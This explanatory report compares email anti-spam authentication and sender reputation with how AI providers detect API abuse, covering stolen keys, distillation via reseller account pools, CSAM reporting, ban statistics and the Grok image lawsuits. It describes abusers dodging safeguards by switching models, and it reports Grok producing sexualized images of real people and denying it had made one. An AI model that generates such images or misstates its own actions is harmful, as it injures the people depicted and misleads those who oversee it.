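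- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a digital signature. The email service signs each message with a secret key, and Gmail tests the signature against a public key.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties these checks to the address the reader sees. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for the same domain that appears in the "From" line. The museum also states what receivers should do with failures: nothing, treat them as suspicious, or reject them.

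Many domains still lack even the first of these. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of 12 million domains, found SPF records on 56.5%.

A message that passes may still be unwanted, but Gmail can now keep a record of the museum's behavior that an impostor can't easily damage or benefit from. Much of that record comes from readers who click "report spam". Google shows large senders their complaint rates. Senders enrolled in Yahoo's Complaint Feedback Loop get a copy of each of their messages that a reader marks as spam, including the full text and technical headers. According to Yahoo's *FAQs*, email services generally enroll on their customers' behalf, so they can trace a complaint to the customer responsible. Yahoo also considers the reputation of the links in a message and of the server and network that sent it.

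Email services often send many customers' messages from the same internet address. Google warns in its *Email sender guidelines* that any one of these customers can damage the reputation of all the others, and that when a shared address reaches its sending limit, everyone using it has to stop sending. Plemel and Chandran of Spamhaus call this the "neighbourhood effect" in *Why do reputable email service providers still get bad traffic?* (2026). It's unfair to a museum if its newsletter is blocked because a spammer uses the same address, but it also gives the email service an urgent reason to remove the spammer. Google tells email services to immediately remove any client who sends spam, and says of their clients that "you're responsible for their sending practices".

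New senders face limits on how fast they can grow. Spam Resource (2026), a blog about email delivery, summarizes Google's advice for a sender whose messages Gmail has started to defer: stop for 15 minutes, send one test message, stay below the earlier volume for a day, and then increase by 25% to 100% a day. Going from 1,000 messages a day to 100,000 takes three weeks at 25% and one week at 100%. Yahoo warns that a sudden spike can make a sender look hijacked.

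These limits reduce the harm a new spammer can do before complaints arrive, and applying them doesn't require judging the content of messages. They also make established accounts, which can already send in bulk, more attractive to thieves.

### The rules for bulk senders

In October 2023 Google announced stricter rules for bulk senders in Kumaran's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Yahoo publicly supported the rules, which took effect in February 2024. Google defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours, counting messages from all subdomains of a domain together. A sender who reaches the threshold once is a bulk sender permanently. Yahoo has similar rules but refuses to name a threshold.

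Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* gives different consequences for different failures:

| Requirement | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|
| SPF and DKIM, with a matching "From" domain | Delay, rejection or the spam folder |
| An encrypted connection and valid server records | Delay, rejection or the spam folder |
| A DMARC record, even one that asks receivers to do nothing | No help from Google with delivery problems |
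| One-click unsubscribing from marketing mail, honored within 48 hours | No help from Google with delivery problems |
| Complaints below 0.3% | No help from Google, and fewer messages reach the inbox |

For a sender of 5,000 messages, a complaint rate of 0.3% means 15 complaints. Google prefers a rate below 0.1%, or fewer than five complaints. A sender that crosses the higher limit loses access to Google's help until its rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row. Its mail also becomes more likely to land in spam, though Google does not automatically reject it. Yahoo also sets its limit at 0.3%, according to Egressif's *Sender Requirements*.

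The industry site DMARC Report notes that Microsoft started rejecting non-compliant bulk mail to Outlook.com and its other consumer services in May 2025. In November 2025, Google began temporarily or permanently rejecting more of the mail that breaks the rules.

Senders responded quickly. Valimail, which sells email authentication, counted 2.5 million domains that adopted authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024. Few laws change the behavior of that many organizations so fast, but Google could because hardly any business can risk losing contact with Gmail's more than 2.5 billion users (Wen, 2024, *Email scams surge over the holiday*).

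### Less unauthenticated mail, but how much less fraud?

Google says that an earlier rule, introduced in 2022, requiring some form of authentication cut the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users by 75%. It told Forbes of a further fall of 65%, or 265 billion messages, in 2024, and Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats those figures.

Neither figure measures fraud, because a museum that never set up DKIM sends unauthenticated mail, while a scammer can send authenticated mail by buying a domain and configuring it properly. In one open collection of phishing emails, *PiMRef* (2025) found that 90% came from accounts or domains the attackers controlled, and only 10% forged the sender's address. The share of forgeries may be low partly because mailbox providers reject many of them before anyone can collect them. But it also means that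 most of the remaining phishing is of a kind these rules were not designed to stop.

Attackers seem to have adapted to DMARC. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (Luo, Young and colleagues, 2024) found that 10.4% of the delivered phishing emails in its sample passed DMARC in January 2020. In 2024 the security company Darktrace found that 62% of 17.8 million phishing emails passed, according to Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024). The samples came from different companies' customers, so the real increase could be much smaller.

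The best sign of less fraud is Wen's report that Gmail users flagged 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Wen credits new security features in Gmail, including a language model trained to recognize spam, so it's hard to say how much the sender rules contributed. Losses that Americans reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025, to $20.9 billion, according to AARP, an organization for older Americans. That doesn't show that the rules failed, because losses might have risen faster without them, and much fraud now avoids email. Text-message phishing grew 40% between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to the *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) from the APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing.

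Many senders also did the minimum. Valimail says most email marketers chose the DMARC setting that asks receivers to do nothing about forgeries. Valimail (2026) reported that the share of domains asking for anything stronger had stalled at 42%. The company has a commercial interest in selling its services to the other 58%, but its point about Google's rule is fair because Google accepts the weakest setting.

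### SendGrid, an email service that customers use through an API

SendGrid is probably the closest precedent for a model API. A customer's software sends it a request with an API key, and SendGrid delivers an email, such as a receipt or a password reset. Like a model provider, it processes the full content of every request, has many customers with users of their own, and can't easily tell a customer from a thief using the customer's key. Its owner, Twilio, said in 2019 that SendGrid handled more than 50 billion emails a month.

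Twilio also published a measure of abuse on its own service, which few companies do. As of March 31, 2019, it classed 99.97% of SendGrid's outgoing mail as legitimate. The remaining 0.03% was about 15 million phishing emails a month.

Twilio's method can err in both directions. Software flags suspicious mail, employees review the suspended accounts, and Twilio counts every message from an account as phishing if they confirm that a phisher used it. Phishing that Twilio never catches therefore counts as legitimate, while a hijacked customer's real receipts may count as phishing. The first error is probably larger, and it gives companies an incentive to look less hard, since they would then report a better rate. A model provider that published a similar rate and explained its method would still tell outsiders more than a list of banned accounts does, because outsiders can't tell whether 10,000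 bans is a lot without knowing the total number of accounts or requests.

In 2020, SendGrid had a wave of account hijackings. Krebs on Security, a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that criminals were cracking customers' passwords, often ones reused on other sites, and selling the accounts to spammers. One seller offered more than 400 accounts, charging $15 for one that could send 40,000 emails a month and $400 for one that could send 10 million, or four cents per thousand emails. The seller advertised that buyers could use an account to create an API key and benefit from SendGrid's good reputation with mailbox providers.

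SendGrid already checked that new customers were legitimate businesses, but the thieves took over accounts that had passed the check. Two-factor authentication, which asks for a code as well as a password, was optional.

Rob McEwen, who runs an anti-spam company, said SendGrid was sending far more spam than any other email service at the time. Angry customers were calling him several times a week. But blocking all mail from SendGrid would have blocked many real businesses, so he made a blocklist of individual SendGrid accounts. This requires each message to contain something that distinguishes the sender's account from others. Safety identifiers would similarly let a model provider tell a developer's users apart.

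Twilio told Krebs that it was working toward mandatory two-factor authentication. That December, it began requiring paying customers to use two-factor authentication, and to send mail with API keys instead of passwords (*API Key and 2FA Requirements Enforced Paid Users*, 2020). Twilio SendGrid extended both requirements to all customers by March 24, 2021 (*Customer Advisory*, 2021). Outside pressure may have sped up the change, though the company says it had already planned it.

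It's unclear how complete that change was. Twilio SendGrid's current advice, *Proactive Steps for Customers Experiencing Account Takeover on SendGrid Accounts*, says that accounts created after March 2024 probably have two-factor authentication on by default and tells other customers to check.

The attacks have continued anyway. In August 2025, Tulachan's *Phishing in the Cloud* described emails sent through SendGrid that warned its customers of a strange login or a changed phone number and linked to a fake login page. In January 2026, the software developer Fred Benenson collected stranger examples in *SendGrid isn’t emailing you about ICE or BLM. It’s a phishing attack*. One claimed that SendGrid would add a "Support ICE" button to every customer's emails, for donations to the US immigration agency. Customers who objected could click a link to opt out, which led to a page that stole their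 passwords. MailGuard's *SendGrid Support Email Phish Now Circulating* (2026) reported another campaign in June.

### Why a stolen account passes every check

Benenson's emails came from the accounts of real organizations, including a nutrition society and a Kenyan business. Suppose a thief takes over the museum's account and sends a fake SendGrid notice. The museum's SPF record lists SendGrid's servers, so SPF passes. SendGrid signs the message with the museum's key, so DKIM passes. The address in the "From" line belongs to the museum, so DMARC passes too. The reader sees the name "SendGrid" beside that address and may not notice that the address isn't SendGrid's. Keepnet, a security company, explains that the checks confirm the sending domain, not the brand the message displays.

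If the recipient enters a password on the fake page, the thieves gain another account they can use to send more notices. The page Benenson described immediately tests the password with SendGrid and also captures the two-factor code, so the measure Twilio adopted after 2020 may not stop this attack.

Like OpenAI's passkeys, two-factor authentication doesn't stop a thief who already has an API key. Twilio SendGrid's advice lists several ways keys leak, such as badly configured websites, outdated plugins and colleagues who share keys insecurely. ITPro's *Hackers hijack Namecheap's email platform to phish its customer base* describes research that found 600 mobile apps leaking keys for SendGrid and two rival services. When SendGrid stopped accepting passwords for sending mail, it removed one weakness but made customers rely more on API keys, which they often fail to protect.

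SendGrid offers an opt-in setting that accepts connections only from internet addresses the customer has approved, which makes a stolen key useless from anywhere else.

Authentication remains useful after an account is hijacked because it identifies which account to suspend. But SendGrid clears the queue of unsent mail before it reactivates the account, so the customer has to resend any legitimate messages.

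### Who could refuse a careless model provider?

Suppose a fraudster uses a model to write a fake invoice and sends it from the museum's account. If recipients complain, Gmail penalizes the museum's domain and perhaps SendGrid too. The model provider faces no penalty, since Gmail doesn't know which model wrote the invoice or whether any model did.

Fraud victims may not know whether AI was used. The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of almost $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The bureau thinks the true figures could be higher. It connected AI to $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* infers that most victims can't recognize AI's role. Some of the remaining losses may have come from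 fraud that didn't use AI.

An app store can remove a model provider's app, and a cloud company can stop selling its model. But neither gets a complaint each time the model writes a scam letter, so they are likely to act only when abuse becomes a public scandal. A mailbox provider, by contrast, can respond to a complaint rate that it measures every day.

Peer pressure among email services also works best on companies that others can do without, and this limit would probably carry over to AI. Luo and colleagues studied more than 800,000 phishing emails that reached employees of thousands of organizations in 2020 and early 2021. Three networks belonging to Amazon and Microsoft sent 31% of them, but these networks also sent 60% of the legitimate mail, and less than 0.1% of what they sent was phishing. No receiver could refuse all mail from those networks. If model output were traceable, a business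 might refuse text from an obscure model seller with a terrible record, but not everything from OpenAI or Google.

The same study suggests that a large company can still control what leaves its own systems. The researchers found fewer than 50 phishing emails from the published addresses of Gmail and Outlook. They think this may be because those services restrict how much mail their users can send and what type. Their data covers only phishing emails that contained a link and were caught by software from the security company Barracuda, so the real number is surely higher.

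### What traceable text and shared abuse data would change

A provider could put a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark, into its model's text so that software can later recognize it. Gmail can treat a missing DKIM signature as suspicious because a sender such as a museum wants receivers to recognize its mail, but it couldn't treat a missing watermark that way, because people also write their own letters. A fraudster who wants to hide where a letter came from can also reword it by hand or with another model.

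Watermarks would still help with the many criminals who are careless. If a reader reported a watermarked phishing email, the mailbox provider could send a copy to the model provider, much as Yahoo now sends copies of reported emails to their senders. If the model provider kept logs, it could then search them for the account that generated the text. After enough reports, outsiders could also compare providers' rates of abuse, provided they knew roughly how much text each model produced and how reliably each watermark survived. Otherwise, a provider with a more reliable watermark would appear to have more abuse because more of it would be detected.

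The watermark should identify the provider but not the customer. A watermark that revealed the account to anyone with the right software would also expose a whistleblower who used a model to polish a complaint about their employer. The provider can still look up the account when it has a good reason.

Sharing abuse data could achieve some of this without watermarks. A mailbox provider could send confirmed phishing emails to several model providers, and each could search its logs for matching text. They would need to handle the messages carefully, since these may contain victims' personal details. Model providers could also tell one another about the payment cards, websites and leaked keys they connect to abuse, so that a fraudster banned by one company would find it harder to move to another.

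But a careless company could join such an arrangement and never search its logs, and the others would be unlikely to find out. In email, by contrast, the receiver sees the abuse whether or not the sender's service cooperates. Shared lists can also spread mistakes. Luo and colleagues cite research that found the sources of email blocklists opaque and of questionable quality. A tutoring company that lost access to every major model because of one provider's error would be worse off than a museum with a blocked newsletter. Each provider should therefore check a reported customer for itself before closing the account.

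## How model providers detect and act on API abuse

Microsoft's customers had their accounts misused to make images, much as criminals hijacked SendGrid accounts to send mail under the account holders' good names. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that people were using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content on the Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites.

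### The stolen Azure keys

Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides its members into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted them and sold access at various prices; and users, who made the images. Many of the images were nonconsensual sexual pictures of celebrities. According to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, the complaint also alleges misogynistic images.

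The people in the pictures suffered the most serious harm. The customers whose keys leaked were also victims, since strangers were using their accounts. Microsoft kept the celebrities' names and the images out of its court filings to protect them, but did not say in its announcement whether it had told the celebrities.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. When the court papers became public in January, members of the group began guessing who the defendants were and blaming one another. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others emailed the lawyers to accuse fellow members. One anonymous email described a proxy service with more than 3,500 users. That is weak evidence of scale, but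 it suggests a business rather than a few people sharing an API key.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more people in the United States but withheld their names in case prosecutors wanted to investigate them. It said it was preparing to refer suspects to the police in several countries. Microsoft's amended complaint alleged that the Hong Kong defendant apparently used stolen Google keys as well, so better security at Microsoft alone would not have stopped him.

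A provider can use a lawsuit to take down a reseller's website, which it can't do by banning accounts. But Microsoft filed its suit more than four months after discovering the abuse, and few providers have its legal budget. Microsoft called the effect a powerful deterrent, based on the alarm in the group's own chat channels, but Anthropic's reports from 2026 describe a busy market in stolen keys. The suit also leaves the main liability question open. Because Microsoft was the plaintiff, the court did not have to decide whether it should have noticed the abuse sooner or what it owed the people in the pictures.

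### From a suspicious request to a ban

A model provider writes a usage policy that forbids things like fraud and hacking, and customers accept it when they sign up. The provider then uses software to look for violations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic runs several "classifiers", versions of its Claude model that each check conversations for a particular kind of violation. The company also compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, using digital fingerprints called hashes.

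Some cases then go to human investigators. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they work out what the user was doing and how, try to identify who is responsible, ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve detection. They can investigate only a small fraction of cases. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day, so nearly all of those bans must have been automated.

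In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI reports banning a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, very likely in Cambodia, who ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. Advertisements for the scam, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Staff then took over on Telegram and pressed the men to pay for increasingly expensive "missions". The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

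Much of the evidence came from the gang's office work. Chinese-speaking supervisors used ChatGPT to communicate with Indonesian-speaking staff, and daily reports included estimates of how much each victim could still pay. One user who wanted tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". A gang that used the API only to write messages, and did its paperwork elsewhere, would leave investigators much less evidence.

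### Who notices first, and how long it takes

Anthropic gets leads from its own detection tools, its enforcement staff, other companies and public sources. It is seldom clear from published cases which lead came first, but outside leads clearly matter. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company began investigating another Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp. WhatsApp is a likely source of such leads because victims receive the messages there and can report them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that started with AI-generated posts on social media.

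In a third case, OpenAI banned accounts that posed as law firms and offered to recover money that people had lost to scammers. The FBI had published a warning about this scheme in August 2025, six months before OpenAI's report. OpenAI didn't say when it first noticed the accounts, so it may have acted before or after the warning.

The delay before a provider acts is even harder to establish. Two cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) give a rough idea for stolen keys:

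- Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and demands payment, took an API key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain.
- A French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks, entirely on stolen keys. From one campaign-management platform he or she took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions.

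These figures measure how long the thieves used the keys, which may include time when Anthropic already suspected them. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they don't show how long such abuse lasts on average. Even so, three weeks is a long time for someone to be breaking into other companies' networks at a customer's expense.

Stolen keys are hard to spot because the thief's requests arrive alongside the owner's. The owner may be the first to notice, when the bill comes. Anthropic stresses that the thieves took every key in these cases from customers' systems, not its own. That is a fair defense against accusations of poor security, but a provider can still help by searching the public places where thieves find keys, canceling any it recognizes, and alerting owners to sudden changes in use.

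OpenAI's reports contain fewer numbers. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned accounts in detail, including the cartoons they made, but doesn't give the number of accounts or the date when OpenAI noticed them. In October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* added a Russian and an Iranian operation. These reports are useful to other investigators who want to recognize the same people, but much less useful for judging how well OpenAI polices its service.

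### Networks of fraudulent accounts

The most detailed figures concern a kind of abuse that hurts the provider itself. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude. It also does not sell Claude in China. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, it accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had reported much larger campaigns:

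| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during ten of those days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

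Anthropic competes with these companies and has campaigned for export controls on China, so it has reasons to make their conduct look as bad as possible. It can count exchanges in its own logs, but outsiders can't easily check which company was behind them. For the February cases, other companies that had seen the same activity confirmed some of Anthropic's conclusions.

Anthropic's figures are the best public evidence on hidden resellers, because the companies that distilled Claude mostly reached it through them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it. Alibaba had access to a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts. When Anthropic banned those, Alibaba quickly moved to another pool, where some accounts also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

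At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 per account, which would be normal for a small business with a popular app. A provider that examines one account at a time could easily miss the campaign. Anthropic therefore looks for signs that accounts are connected and tries to trace them to one organization before acting against the whole group. If it suspects resale, it can also demand proof of identity.

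This approach takes time, during which the provider may be serving customers it already suspects. Anthropic detected the campaign by MiniMax, one of the three companies in the February report, while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It is unclear how much of this traffic Anthropic could have stopped sooner. If a provider watched a fraud ring this way, it would be answering the ring's requests after learning what they were for. A few days of investigation should be easy to defend under the aiding and abetting test in *Taamneh*, but months of paid service would be much harder to defend.

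The resellers also deceive their own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some users' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Anthropic's servers therefore received confidential material, including working passwords, from people who had never chosen to deal with the company. Anthropic then described several of these users in a public report, without naming them. Investigating abuse can therefore intrude on the privacy of people who have done nothing to the provider and don't know it has their data.

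Another group, which spoke Russian and Ukrainian, advertised cheap access to Claude. Its customers instead got a different model and software that stole their real Anthropic logins for sale to other resellers.

Anthropic alleges that MiniMax went further and set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. An identity check might have found a properly registered company with a plausible business.

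By October, Anthropic thought its defenses were working. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it estimated from early evidence that new methods had cut the data that distillation campaigns collected by 90% to 99%. The estimate depends on Anthropic recognizing the campaigns that remain, so if a company has learned to hide its campaign better, the reduction would look larger than it is.

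Some of Anthropic's countermeasures against using Claude's answers to train competing models have no equivalent for other kinds of abuse. For example, Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes its answers less useful for training but hardly affects ordinary customers. A provider can't make scam letters less useful to fraudsters without also making genuine business letters less useful to everyone else.

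Safeguards on one model can also push abusers to other models. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because they thought the safeguards there were weaker.

Anthropic probably knows so much about distillation because distillation hurts Anthropic itself. Similarly, the Dutch hosting company that ignored most complaints dealt promptly with attacks that clogged its own network. Anthropic has done more than that company about abuse that mainly hurts other people, but it has not published comparable totals for such abuse, for example scams.

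### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

American law generally lets a provider decide whether to report a scam, but it requires providers to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Under Section 2258A of the federal criminal code, an online provider that gains actual knowledge of apparent CSAM must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. The provider must then preserve the material for a year. A provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offense if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer.

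The duty to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) covers services that offer the public computer storage or processing, which seems to include a model API. OpenAI and Anthropic both send reports. The federal definition of CSAM includes computer-generated images that people can't distinguish from photographs of a real child, as well as pictures altered to show an identifiable child. A provider may therefore have to report its own model's output as well as what customers upload.

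But the same section doesn't require providers to monitor their customers or search for CSAM. One reason is that the Constitution usually requires police to get a warrant before they search. If the law forced companies to search, courts might treat them as agents of the police and might then exclude the evidence from a trial.

A company that doesn't look for child sexual abuse material will have little to report. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic described only hash matching, which finds already identified images, and reported 613 pieces of content. It later added a classifier that recognizes new material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports, of which 12,614 came from hash matching, 2,018 came from the classifier, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. The remaining 254 are unexplained.

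Without the classifier, Anthropic would probably have missed most of those 2,018 cases. The overall increase is harder to interpret because Anthropic switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, and it may also have had more users. A provider may report higher numbers than its competitors because it has more abuse or because it searches for abuse more thoroughly.

Anthropic says it screens uploads on its "first-party services". That probably excludes Claude when it is sold through another company's cloud, and the transparency page doesn't specify whether Anthropic's own API is included. A developer whose users upload photographs therefore can't be sure that Anthropic checks them. OpenAI is clearer that it scans incoming images, even for customers with zero data retention.

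For other crimes, providers can choose to contact the police, but the Stored Communications Act restricts what some online services may voluntarily tell the government about the content of customers' communications. The Act has exceptions for NCMEC reports, for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, and for disclosures that protect the company's rights or property. How the Act applies to a model API is not settled. OpenAI and Anthropic say they share information about serious cases with the authorities.

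Government agencies seldom ask Anthropic for user data. In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts and received two government requests for content, 20 for other records and no emergency requests. Police may have learned about some of the banned users in other ways, and most of those users had probably committed no crime worth investigating. Still, losing the account is likely to be the only consequence for nearly everyone a provider bans. Anthropic also asks agencies to approach the customer first, which works for an honest business such as a tutoring company but would warn a customer who is involved in the abuse.

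### Customers with little or no monitoring

Some contracts limit how much a provider can learn, as OpenAI's zero-retention terms do. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, approved Azure customers could similarly turn off the storage and human review of their prompts. Amazon told customers of Bedrock, its service for using other companies' models, that it did not store their prompts or the models' answers and that the models' developers could not see them.

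Customers often have good reasons to want these terms. A hospital doesn't want strangers reading its patients' records, and a law firm may have a professional duty to keep its clients' files confidential. Automated checks can still run under such a contract, as OpenAI's do. But if a victim complains a week later, the provider has to ask the customer what happened. The customer may have kept good logs, but may also be responsible for the abuse.

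Selling models through cloud platforms also separates the company that knows the model from the company that can see the traffic. The fraudulent networks in Anthropic's February report spread their requests across Anthropic's own API and other companies' clouds. If each company sees only its own share of the requests, none may recognize the whole network. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of abuse with cloud providers and other AI companies, which should help, though it hasn't published how often a shared warning leads to a ban.

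Customers with these exemptions are also less likely to appear in threat reports because their text isn't kept. A provider could therefore lower its published abuse figures by exempting more customers.

### 11.4 million bans

Anthropic publishes more about its bans than OpenAI does in its threat reports. Anthropic's transparency pages give ban totals for both halves of 2025 and the first half of 2026. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic also listed appeals.

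| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 2.9% | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The nearly eightfold increase in six months does not mean that eight times as many people misused Claude, because one reseller with 20,000 accounts adds 20,000 to the total. Anthropic's definition may also have changed. In 2025 it described bans for breaking its usage policy, while its 2026 page also mentions its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. The total could therefore include people who used Claude harmlessly from an unsupported country such as China, as well as ransomware gangs.

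The rise in successful appeals is more worrying, because it suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts. The 42,000 overturned bans are only 0.4% of all bans, but most banned users never appealed. If their bans were wrong as often as those of people who did appeal, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The real number is probably far lower, since a reseller with thousands of throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal. But innocent people often don't appeal either, as Section 512's counter-notices showed. Some overturned bans may also have been reasonable at the time, for example if a thief was using the account.

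It matters a great deal whether these were free chat accounts or developers with users of their own, and Anthropic's totals don't separate the two. To judge how well it handles API abuse, an outsider would also need to know:

- how many complaints it received from victims and researchers, and how many it confirmed
- how long it took to act after a complaint or its own first warning
- how long banned customers waited for an answer to an appeal
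- how much abuse it missed, estimated by having people check a random sample of traffic

The last, a random sample, is the most difficult. Unlike Twilio's figure for SendGrid, it would include abuse the provider had missed. But the provider would have to read innocent customers' text, and couldn't include customers whose text it has promised not to keep.

The other three would be fairly easy to publish. The Digital Services Act already requires online hosts to count the notices they receive and report the median time they take to act. Anthropic files a report under the Act, but only for certain features of Claude.ai, its chat service. The overview of that report does not mention the API.

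## Grok image abuse through xAI's own service and third-party apps

Microsoft sued people who had stolen access to its image model, but the people suing xAI say the company offered its image feature to the public. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns the social network X and has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. In August 2025 it launched an image and video generator for its model, Grok, with a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity. On December 24 it began letting all X users tag Grok under a photograph and ask for an altered version, which Grok then posted publicly.

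Users soon asked Grok to undress people, mostly women. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) cites two estimates of how many sexualized images resulted. The *New York Times* conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts over nine days contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate a total of about 3 million sexualized images of men, women and children.

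Two proposed class actions followed in the federal court in San José. One concerns images that Grok posted on X. The other began with an app that apparently belonged to another company, so it was the more direct test of a model provider's liability for its API customers.

### The January suit over images on X

The law firm Berger Montague filed the first suit on January 23, 2026, for a woman in South Carolina. She had posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on January 2, and the next morning she found that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. According to the complaint, X at first refused to remove the image, and Grok denied having made it. X removed it on the third day, after more than 100 people had seen it. She had missed about five hours of work without pay.

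Her claims include defective design, negligence, public nuisance, defamation and the commercial use of her likeness. xAI's model made the image, Grok's account posted it and xAI's social network displayed it, with no third-party developer or reseller involved. xAI could therefore have refused the request, as any model provider can, and deleted the image, as a host can. Section 230 would probably not protect xAI if the court treats a model's output as the company's own content.

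The most damaging allegations concern what xAI did after the abuse became public. On January 8 it limited image editing on X to paying subscribers, and when users asked Grok to undress women, it began replying with a link to buy a subscription. The next day, researchers estimated that Grok was still producing 1,500 such images an hour. A week later xAI announced that it would block sexual edits of real people in some places. The complaint says the change had an effect in the United Kingdom but not in the United States. If these allegations are true, xAI looks more like the morphine seller in *Direct Sales*, which kept selling after a warning, than like the platforms in *Taamneh*.

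The case now has four plaintiffs, one of whom says her father used Grok to alter photographs of her as a child. So far the two sides have mostly argued about procedure. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI asked the judge to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to move it to Texas, where X's terms require users to sue. The plaintiffs replied that xAI had not shown they agreed to those terms. The judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, and has let the plaintiffs keep their names secret. None of these rulings decides whether xAI is liable.

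### The March suit and the app on the phone

Three young women from Tennessee, two of them minors, sued xAI on March 16. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), an anonymous Instagram user had warned one of them in December 2025 that someone she knew was circulating sexual images of her. The acquaintance had made them from ordinary photographs, including one from her school's homecoming. His server on the chat service Discord held images of at least 18 other girls, many from the same school. He also traded her images on Telegram for sexual images of other children. Police arrested him in late December.

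The police told one girl's mother that he had used xAI's technology through an app on his phone. The complaint builds a theory of API liability on this:

1. The app's owner had bought access to Grok, either as a licensee or in some other way.
2. Grok runs only on xAI's servers, so every request made through the app went to xAI.
3. xAI's servers therefore made the illegal images, stored them and sent them out.
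4. xAI used the app as a "cut-out or middleman" to profit from the abuse while trying to avoid liability.

The plaintiffs make these allegations "on information and belief", which means that they think them true but don't yet have direct proof.

The complaint makes 13 claims. Three rely on Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain child exploitation crimes sue for damages. A victim can claim $150,000 without proving the size of her loss, so a class of a thousand could claim $150 million. But the plaintiffs would have to show that xAI knowingly produced, distributed or possessed the images. They say xAI knew that Grok could make such images and that people were using it to do so. A court might require knowledge of the particular images, which would be much harder to prove when software handled the request in seconds. Another claim, under a federal trafficking law, accuses xAI of profiting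 from a sex-trafficking venture.

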